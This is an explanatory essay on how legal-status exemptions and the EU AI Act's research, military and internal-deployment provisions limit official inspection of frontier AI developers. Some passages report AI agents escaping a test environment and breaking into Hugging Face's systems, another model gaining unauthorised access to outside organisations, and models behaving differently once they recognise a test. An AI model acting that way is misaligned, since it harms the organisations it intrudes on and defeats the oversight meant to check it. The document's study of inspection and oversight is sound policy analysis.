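# Legal-status exemptions and the limits of government inspection of AI development

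## How legal status can limit inspection

Governments have begun to give officials inspection powers over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and the organisations that build them. These are legal powers to demand documents, question staff, test a model or enter premises, backed by a penalty for refusal. Some of these powers are weaker or do not apply because of what an organisation is (a university, a church, a charity) or how the law classifies its work (scientific research, military work, an open-source release). A rule that removes or reduces oversight on either ground is a legal-status exemption. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains a broad exemption that leaves models built solely for scientific research outside the law's scope.

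A developer might train a very large language model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on 40 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). It rents a data centre, employs two hundred people and, for now, uses the model only in its own offices. If the developer is an ordinary company, a regulator may be able to ask for its safety tests, probe the model and perhaps inspect its premises. The regulator might not be able to make the same demands if the owner were a university, a church, a charity or an open-source project that plans to let anyone use, alter and share the model, even if the chips and staff were the same and the model could write the same computer virus.

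### What there is to inspect, and how deeply

The developer holds most of what an inspector would want to see. This includes the model's weights, which are its parameters at the end of training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The developer also has the source code, the training logs, the results of its own safety tests and the records of its computing facilities, and its staff know things that nobody wrote down. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly forty sources of information that an auditor might ask for. One is a version of the model with few of its safeguards, which shows a tester what the model can do when it does not refuse. Another is compute records, which let an auditor compare declared chip use with logged use and perhaps find an undisclosed training run. The list is meant for private auditors, but a government inspector would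 want much the same information.

Outside access comes in several levels, the lowest being published reports that anyone can read. Developers issue "system cards" that describe a model's properties and risks, and California's and New York's laws on frontier AI also require large developers to post their safety frameworks online (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). But the developer largely chooses what to include. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely lets an outsider tell under what conditions a test took place, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result.

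Officials can also request documents on subjects they choose. The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks) on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One batch concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In each request, the Office must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

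Documents give an inspector the developer's own account of itself. Testing the model lets the inspector examine it directly, and what the inspector learns depends on how much access the test allows. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a proposal for investigating AI incidents, divides this access into three regimes.

Black-box access covers a model's inputs, outputs and other outwardly visible behaviour. Grey-box access adds records of the model in use, such as its logs and instructions, and white-box access adds the weights, the training data and the code that produced them. According to *AI Forensics* (2026), an outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with black-box access and gets more only if the holder of the model cooperates.

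The law can compel that cooperation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a general-purpose model may ask for its source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. They may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and may have the developer switch off logging that would record what the officials did. Some tests need less access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests black-box access for a minor update to an existing model and grey-box access for a release with a significant jump in capability.

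Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how many layers of a target model it could see. When the task was to estimate whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. When the task was to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the inner layers was decisive. The results suggest that the access a regulator needs depends on what it is looking for. They are limited evidence of how much access it needs to a frontier model, because the targets in both tasks were small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves.

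Entry to premises is the highest level of access. An inspector on site can see the machines, question people who did not prepare the file, and follow a procedure from start to finish. But the value of this access depends on its terms. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

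Access that depends on a company's consent is also not an inspection power, however extensive it is. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks AI companies to give the US government early access to their models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). A company can decline without breaking any rule. By contrast, the British government tabled a clause in October 2026 for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes as giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, with sanctions for those that do not comply.

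### Three ways in which status matters

A scope exclusion puts an activity outside a law altogether. For example, the EU AI Act does not apply to an AI system or model that its developer specifically built and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Commission's powers to request documents and test models come from the Act, so it cannot use them where the Act does not apply. The exclusion depends on the model's purpose, so a university that sells access to its model is not exempt simply because it is a university, and a company could in principle qualify. The exclusion for military, defence and national security systems also depends on purpose and applies "regardless of the type of entity", according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*.

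A reduced-duty exemption removes some of a developer's legal duties but keeps the developer subject to the law. The standard example is open-source release in the EU. Developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. The transparency section of the code's third draft covered all general-purpose models except those released under a qualifying free and open-source licence (Digital Watch, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A developer who used that exception was still regulated as a provider of a general-purpose model.

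A procedural protection permits an inspection but requires extra steps first. A judge's warrant is the familiar example, and American tax law has a more elaborate one for churches. Under section 7611 of the Internal Revenue Code, the tax authority may open an inquiry into a church only if a high-level Treasury official reasonably believes, based on facts recorded in writing, that the church may not qualify for its exemption or may owe tax. The church must receive written notice of the inquiry, then a second notice, with the offer of a conference, at least 15 days before anyone examines its records. These rules do not apply to criminal investigations. The section concerns tax, not AI, but it shows how far a legislature can slow an inspection without removing the power to inspect.

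The difference matters when an official wants a specific record, such as the imaginary developer's training logs. Under a scope exclusion, the official has no ground in that law to ask for them, though another law may provide one. Under a reduced-duty exemption, the official may well be able to ask, but the developer may never have prepared the logs because it had no duty to. Under a procedural protection, the official gets the logs weeks or months later, if the reasons for requesting them are judged sufficient.

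Size thresholds also exempt some developers, but they apply regardless of legal form. Under the California and New York laws, a developer is "large" if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. A charity with revenue of $20 million falls below the revenue threshold, just as a start-up with the same revenue does. A charity that grows past the thresholds gets no relief for being a charity unless a separate rule provides it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act likewise direct support for innovation towards small and medium-sized firms and "small mid-cap" ones.

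Confidentiality rules govern what happens to information only after the inspector has obtained it. The European Commission may not disclose business secrets that it obtains in proceedings against a developer, except under set terms. Outside experts who test models on its behalf must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. If the file contains another company's documents, unredacted copies go only to a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts.

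Developers sometimes argue that the need for secrecy justifies refusing inspection, and their concern is real. Goyal and colleagues point out that even the ordinary interface customers use to query a model can help someone extract training data or copy the model's abilities. But Kwon and Casper observe that other high-stakes industries protect commercial secrets while letting regulators verify what they need to. Secrecy is therefore more a reason to handle information carefully than to exempt developers from inspection.

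### Training compute as a trigger

Before any question of status comes up, a law has to pick out the models worth inspecting. Many do this by training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. The unit is the floating point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind that computers store with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the total at six operations per parameter per token. For the imaginary developer that gives

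6 × 10^12 parameters × (4 × 10^13) tokens = 2.4 × 10^26 operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The imaginary model used 24 times that many, so it exceeds both this threshold and the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, regardless of who owns it.

Legislators like using compute as a measure for practical reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, that a developer can estimate it before building the model, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it from outside. The report also lists defects. Different types of model use vastly different amounts of compute, better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount can achieve, and compute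 doesn't measure how widely people use the model. The report concludes that compute works best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers may need further scrutiny.

A fixed computation threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects, as its median estimate, that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will have passed 10^26. Other models will reach frontier capability while staying below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques for achieving this, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and using more computation than would otherwise be optimal when the model answers. Regulators also rely on the figures that developers report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism in the jurisdictions it examined for checking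 that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

### Why exemptions exist, and why they cause concern

Each exemption protects something. *Recital 25*, in the part of the EU AI Act that gives its reasons, bases the research exclusion on respect for "freedom of science" and the wish not to undermine research. *Update on Churches Examinations Under IRC 7611*, a training text for tax officials by Gonzalez, Miller and Jones, says Congress wrote the church procedures to minimize confrontations between church and state, and to settle a church's tax liability quickly without unnecessary examination of its records. Those who publish code or model weights can appeal to freedom of speech. Privacy is at stake whenever an official reads staff messages, user data or a church's lists of members and donors. The cost of a compliance department, minor for a large company,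 could close a laboratory of ten people.

One argument against generous exemptions is that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. Kwon and Casper write that developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start new training runs. A careless instruction or a malicious employee could cause harm with such a system before it is released. The Hugging Face breach caused actual harm and began in a test. Goyal and colleagues add that it did not trigger mandatory reporting in California, because the state's law covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents" that excludes model behaviour during an evaluation. Regulators of other dangerous technologies get involved earlier. American nuclear plants have government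 inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

The owner's legal form does not change any of this. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same file whether the server belongs to a church or a company. It is less clear whether exemptions for such owners are a serious problem today, because few universities or churches could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. If only a handful of companies can, the exemptions may reduce safety only slightly while protecting things worth protecting. That defence weakens as such runs become more common, and it fails if a company can gain an exemption by relabelling its work. Kwon and Casper cite scholars who warn that firms could escape the AI Act by structuring commercial work as research and development.

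Such a label is hard to check. To know whether a law covers a model kept in-house, a regulator needs to know how much compute went into it, what it can do and what the developer uses it for, but the regulator often cannot compel this information until it has shown that the law applies. Kwon and Casper describe this circular problem for models that never leave the company, and a claim of legal status can create the same one. If a developer says that its model serves only science, testing that claim about purpose and use may require an inspection that the exemption would rule out if it applied.

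## What the European Commission may inspect

*Article 88* of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act on a model but cannot open a case of their own. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, the amended text of *Article 75* allows it to ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office must then pass on whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days.

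### Requests for information

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, as published by activeMind.legal, it may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, or for "any additional information" needed to check compliance. The documentation covers the model's architecture, training, testing and data, and the computing resources and energy used, according to the European Commission's general FAQ. Providers of models with systemic risk must also run adversarial tests, assess risks, record serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft, and the Commission can ask to see the records that all these duties produce.

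The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office, can also prompt a request, but it must show that it needs the information for its own work.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request. It may do the same before asking for access to a model, when the talks can cover internal testing, safeguards and procedures. The Act makes these dialogues optional for the AI Office, so a developer cannot delay a demand by insisting on one.

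### Access to the model

The AI Office needs a stronger reason to evaluate a model, which involves officials testing it themselves, than to request information about it. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it may evaluate a model to check compliance if its requests for information did not produce enough. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate dangers at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel. This second ground does not require a request for information first, so the AI Office can test the most capable models sooner than less capable ones. In every case it must consult the European AI Board, through which the member states take part.

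The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 can give officials almost complete access to an AI system. This includes the weights, the code, the hosting infrastructure and whatever employees can access. Officials may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. A tester might, for example, suppress the internal activity that appears when a model recognises a test, then see whether the model behaves worse.

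The Commission makes each demand in a decision that names the technical means, the components and the deadline. The decision may set minimum speeds, so that a developer cannot hamper a test with a slow connection. The Commission may also have logging switched off, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. If logging stayed on, a developer could read the officials' queries, learn what they were looking for, and perhaps train the model to do well on those questions.

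Access must still be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". An official who only wanted to know whether a public chatbot refuses to help with weapons would struggle to justify demanding the model's weights.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through a procurement procedure. The experts must be independent of AI developers. To judge independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because a strict ban could exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Each expert files a declaration of interest, and the developer may object,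 giving reasons. The Commission may end an appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not qualify, or if the expert fails to protect the developer's secrets.

### Defence rights and fines

The Commission can use all these powers before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

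Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The draft regulation had set the minimum at 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings.

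The Commission may ask a developer that claims business secrecy to justify the claim for each document and to supply redacted copies. If the developer does not, the Commission may treat the documents as non-confidential. When the Commission plans to disclose something that the developer considers secret, the developer has a week to object. The Commission must then issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing it. The outside advisers who read other companies' unredacted papers must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation's end.

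Refusing a request for information, answering it misleadingly and refusing access to a model are each grounds for a fine under the European Commission's *Article 101*, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = max(0.03 × turnover, €15 million).

At a turnover of €500 million, 3% of turnover equals €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. Non-profit status does not lower the limit, so a charity with a yearly income of €20 million can be fined up to €15 million, three-quarters of its income, although 3% would be only €600,000. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

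The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for documents or access restarts this period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

### Which developers the powers reach

The powers apply only to providers that have placed a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets each of these conditions.

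As a rough criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training the imaginary developer's model took 2.4 × 10^26 operations, 2,400 times that threshold. A model that only plays chess or predicts the weather is not general-purpose, even if its training took more than 10^23 operations, because it cannot perform a wide range of tasks.

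The definition of a provider includes any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A university, church or charity can therefore be a provider, wherever it is based. Article 92 also covers associations with no legal personality, requiring the people who represent them to give the Commission access. When a consortium builds a model, the provider is usually its coordinator.

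Placing on the market is the condition most likely to exclude a non-commercial developer. It means first supplying the model in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays for it. The guidelines give downloads, cloud services and chatbots as examples of ways to place a model on the market. The Act does not define "commercial activity".

The guidelines refer readers to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, which describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context. This can include supply by a non-profit organisation. Whether supply counts as commercial depends partly on how regular it is and what the organisation intends, and occasional supply by charities or hobbyists normally does not count. A charity that sells access to its model is therefore engaged in a commercial activity, and one that runs a free public chatbot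 all year may well be. A church that lets only its own staff study its model has not supplied it to anyone.

A university group that uploads its weights once, for free, is a harder case. The guidelines list uploading to a public repository as a way of placing a model on the market, but a single upload by academics may not be a commercial activity. A footnote on the 10^23 threshold slightly favours the group. The Commission disregarded some smaller models when setting the threshold, because non-commercial groups had trained them only for research and it considered them unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover. This explains the choice of threshold but does not create an exemption. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

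Under the guidelines, a model used only internally still counts as placed on the market if the processes it is used in are essential for providing a product or service to others, or affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that screened job applicants with an unreleased model would seem to meet this test. The imaginary developer, which uses its model only in its own offices, might not, though it could if the model writes the code for a product it sells. The guidelines leave such questions to case-by-case assessment.

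A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, so the Commission may hear about a large model before its training ends. But a developer that never means to supply its model to anyone can argue that it is not a provider and has no duty to notify. The Commission would then face the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because it can demand information only from providers.

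### Entry to premises

The Commission has no express power to enter a developer's premises to inspect a general-purpose model. Article 92 provides for access through APIs (interfaces that let software query a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools". Access to the hosting infrastructure could, on a generous reading, include a visit to the data centre, but an implementing regulation cannot create a power the Act lacks. Officials can put questions to the company under Article 91, but neither article expressly lets them interview an engineer.

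Other EU laws give the Commission broader inspection powers. In competition cases, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations, and with a court's permission they can search private homes. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, they can enter the premises of very large platforms and ask them to explain their algorithms.

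The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added comparable powers over AI systems (products built on models, such as chatbots) rather than models. Under the Act's original wording, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, the AI Office already had the powers of a market surveillance authority, a product-safety regulator, over systems built by the model's own developer. The Omnibus made the Office solely responsible for most of these systems and extended its remit to systems built by another company in the same group and to those inside very large platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some fields, including critical infrastructure and the courts.

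Under the new inspection powers in *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. While member states were still negotiating the text, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared these powers to those in competition law.

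Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects a breach. But the judge cannot review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the decision to inspect was lawful. This procedural protection applies whatever the developer's legal form.

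For frontier AI, the biggest limit may be that the power covers only premises in the EU. Officials could enter an American developer's office in Dublin but not its headquarters or data centres in the United States. They also could not use Article 75a to enter any premises of a developer that releases only a model and builds no system on it.

An inspection of a chatbot might turn up evidence about the model underneath. Article 75a lets officials use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the rules on models. Officials therefore appear free to use such evidence in a case about a model, though a developer could object that they had obtained it through a power meant only for systems. The rule is clearer for platform law. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, officials may use information from an AI Act case in a Digital Services Act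 case, or vice versa, only if the company agrees.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. The Commission was already talking to developers during the year in between. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice, with formal powers for when those talks are not enough.

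The first formal step, a set of requests for information, came within the month, but sources disagree on the date. Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI developers, so he probably saw the requests himself. The earlier date also fits Euractiv's 26 August report, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

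According to Mondaq, the more than 30 companies that were asked about copyright and training data had not taken part in the informal dialogues. This suggests that developers who cooperate early may avoid some formal demands. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their safety duties.

He also notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a developer. Under Article 75a, a company may decline a "simple request" about an AI system, and risks a fine only if it replies with incorrect or misleading information. Article 91, which covers requests about models, does not distinguish simple requests from others, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request.

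By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It had not named the companies, and receiving a request does not imply that a company has broken the law. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it information that developers do not volunteer. None of these accounts, the latest from Mätzler on 2 December, mentions an evaluation under Article 92, an on-site inspection or a fine.

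In the hardest test so far, the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents in the summer, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had judged that the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

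Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely dispute is whether the OpenAI agents' escape from a test falls outside the Act, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If the models involved were already on sale, that exception would not help the companies. The guidelines also treat a model's development and later use as one lifecycle. If a model was unreleased, its developer has a stronger argument that the Commission had no power to ask.

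## Research and military exclusions in the EU AI Act

The Commission's power to question a developer about an unreleased model depends largely on how far the AI Act excludes research. The Act excludes research through three overlapping rules, each of which is worded differently and stops applying at a different point. It has a separate exclusion for military and national security work.

### The three research rules

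Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. The exclusion has no time limit and lasts as long as science remains the only purpose. Under Recital 25, any other system stays under the Act even if people use it for research, so a commercial chatbot is still regulated when a chemist asks it about solvents.

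Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on an AI system or model from the Act until the developer places that system or model on the market or puts it into service. The work can be commercial, since recital 25 expressly includes "product-oriented" research. The exclusion therefore covers a company training and testing a chatbot it plans to sell, until the company releases the chatbot or starts using it.

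The research exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) explains that anyone who tests a high-risk system this way must either meet a set of conditions, including preparing a testing plan, or work in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for trying out new systems.

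The remaining rule is part of the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), which excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The duties for general-purpose AI models therefore do not apply to them.

| Provision | What it excludes | What ends the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models built and used solely for scientific research | Any other purpose |
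| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development work on a system or model | Release, first use, or testing in real-world conditions |
| Article 3(63) | Models in research or prototyping, from the definition of a general-purpose model | Placing the model on the market |

Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. But it also says that the duties for models should not apply when a model is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind them.

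### A company's model that does AI research

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and, instead of releasing it, uses it to develop a successor. The model writes training code, runs experiments and analyses the results. The developer could call this research, but a regulator could consider it everyday use of a finished and very powerful tool.

Companies have good reasons to work this way. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The main worry is that models could improve their successors faster than people can check the results.

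*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines whether the Act covers internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation without releasing it to others. Pistillo finds four arguments that it does.

His most direct argument relies on the phrase "putting into service". The Act applies to any provider, wherever it is based, that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying the system "for own use in the Union". The Act does not define supply, but other EU product laws suggest that it means making something available. The definition of an AI system does not require its users to be outside the organization that developed it. A developer that gives its European staff an internal system has therefore put that system into service.

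Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing a system on the market, which depends on what counts as a commercial activity. An EU regulation from 2023 defines that term to include use in a trader's own business, so a company that supplies a tool to its own staff might qualify. He admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market". It would also leave little difference between that phrase and "putting into service".

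Two further arguments depend on where people use the system or its output. The Act covers deployers in the EU, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A developer's Dublin office could be a deployer of a system that only the developer's staff can use. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. If engineers in Dublin ran an experiment that an internal system in California had designed, the Act could apply.

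Even if these arguments about own use, deployers and output are right, an inspector might have little to enforce. They concern AI systems, and the Act's heaviest duties for systems fall on high-risk uses such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure, which do not include AI research. The duties that matter most here, such as assessing systemic risk and protecting the weights, apply to general-purpose models, as do the Commission's powers to evaluate a model. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the model inside the system is covered.

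#### The objections

The strongest textual objection is that the Act applies to general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Article 2(1) mentions "putting into service" only for systems, so a developer could argue that internal use never triggers the duties for models. Article 3(63) seems to support this reading.

Pistillo argues that, under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer puts an AI system built on it into service for its own staff. A model on its own is only a file of numbers, so to do research it needs software around it, access to the company's code and permission to run experiments, and together these make an AI system. He adds that otherwise the Act would, oddly, cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

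This answer is plausible, but it relies heavily on a recital. Article 3 defines placing on the market as supply on the EU market, while recital 97 would treat some models as placed on the market even though nobody outside the company can obtain them. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Pistillo rejects a broad reading of recital 109 because a recital cannot depart from the Act's articles. A developer could use the same argument against his reliance on recital 97.

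The developer could also cite recital 97's exception for purely internal processes, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. Research on a successor is probably essential to a product, and so outside the exception, if the successor is a commercial model and the internal model does much of the research. This is less clear if the research may never lead to a product. For a model as large as the imaginary developer's, the sentence about systemic risk favours the regulator.

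The developer might instead claim that the model serves science and so falls under Article 2(6). Pistillo reads that exclusion narrowly, because the words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that science must be the only purpose of both building and using the model. He concludes that improving a commercial model is not scientific research under Article 2(6), since recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately.

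The Act does not define scientific research or product research, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Its category for product research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. These definitions yield two tests, one based on scale and one on purpose.

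In AI, he suggests, science would include small models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, and models built to study how neural networks work inside. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently, or to fix weaknesses in existing products, would be product-oriented. The imaginary developer's project would fail both tests because it uses a rented data centre to build a commercial successor.

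Pistillo does not claim the borrowed tests are decisive. Scale can mislead, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. Purpose can also be hard to determine. A model might discover a new learning method in what looks like basic research, and the company might then use that method to train its next product.

The last objection rests on Article 2(8). Pistillo's answer is convincing, because that provision exempts the work of developing a model, and the hypothetical developer's model is already finished and in use. In practice, it is hard to decide when development ends, since a company may keep training a model while its engineers come to rely on it, without ever setting a date when testing stops and use begins.

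#### How the rules could fit together

Pistillo reconciles the provisions by reading them chronologically. The Act does not cover research and development before deployment. Once a system is deployed, whether to customers or employees, the Act covers both the system and any general-purpose model it contains. The only exception is a system or model built and used solely for science. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) gives a shorter version of the same account.

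On this reading, the imaginary developer would be covered if its European staff used the system. This is probably the most coherent reading of a badly coordinated set of provisions, but Pistillo calls the matter an open question. A developer that kept the model, its users and its output outside the EU would seem not to be covered by any of the four arguments until it released something there.

### Duties that begin before release

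Under the European Commission's guidelines, each model has a single lifecycle that begins with the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which the model learns from most of its data.

Under the Code of Practice, signatories should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that lifecycle, and should continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. When signatories report on a model, they must describe any use of it to develop or evaluate other models.

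This seems to contradict Article 2(8), which excludes development. Pistillo avoids the conflict by separating the question of whether the Act covers a model from the question of what the provider of a covered model should have done before releasing it. The lifecycle duties concern only the second question. A developer that releases its model in the EU can expect the Commission to ask for risk assessments from the training period, but one that never releases anything can still argue that it is not a provider. Between training and release, a developer could cite the Act against the non-binding guidelines.

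Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how this arrangement handles internal models. The first is one of scope, because the boundary between excluded research and regulated use is unclear. The Code of Practice narrows this gap with its lifecycle approach, but it lets each signatory set its own risk tiers and decide how much risk to accept. A company could classify internal use as low risk and avoid the strictest safeguards.

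They also identify a gap in how the code handles gradual change. A company might retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools and link it to other models. The code requires an updated assessment when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined". Each change could be too small to meet that standard even if the combined effect was large. Customers who want a stable product usually force a company to release distinct versions, and regulators can check a model when a new version is released. An internal model may have no distinct versions, which would leave regulators without an obvious time to check it.

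The last gap is in the information European regulators receive about models that stay in-house. They mainly get the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. The company submits a detailed report, with test results and a description of what the model can do, only when it places the model on the market. Until then, the regulator may learn of a serious incident but know little about the model.

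Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, before the Commission could use its powers over models. These powers give officials much deeper access than the code's reports do, since officials can demand the weights. But these powers do little to close the information gap, because the circular problem of establishing jurisdiction remains.

### Commercial work under a research label

An unclear boundary can also encourage abuse. The legal scholar Liane Colonna raised this concern in a 2023 chapter on the research exemption, subtitled *A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?* Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that lighter rules apply to it. Wernick and Meding call her chapter the most in-depth study of the Act's research exceptions.

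A company might, for example, move its most capable model into a separate research laboratory and call the laboratory's purpose scientific. The staff would publish some papers while the product teams quietly used what the model discovered. The exclusion should stop applying as soon as the model serves a product, because Article 2(6) requires scientific research to be the "sole" purpose. But the proof would be in internal messages and code, so the same circular problem would arise.

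Pistillo notices another possible route to exclusion. Article 2(6) covers AI systems "or" AI models built for science. A company could place a general-purpose model built for sale inside a system designed only for research, and the wording leaves open whether the system would then be excluded even though the model is not. This matters less for a model already on the market, since the duties for the model continue whether or not the system is excluded.

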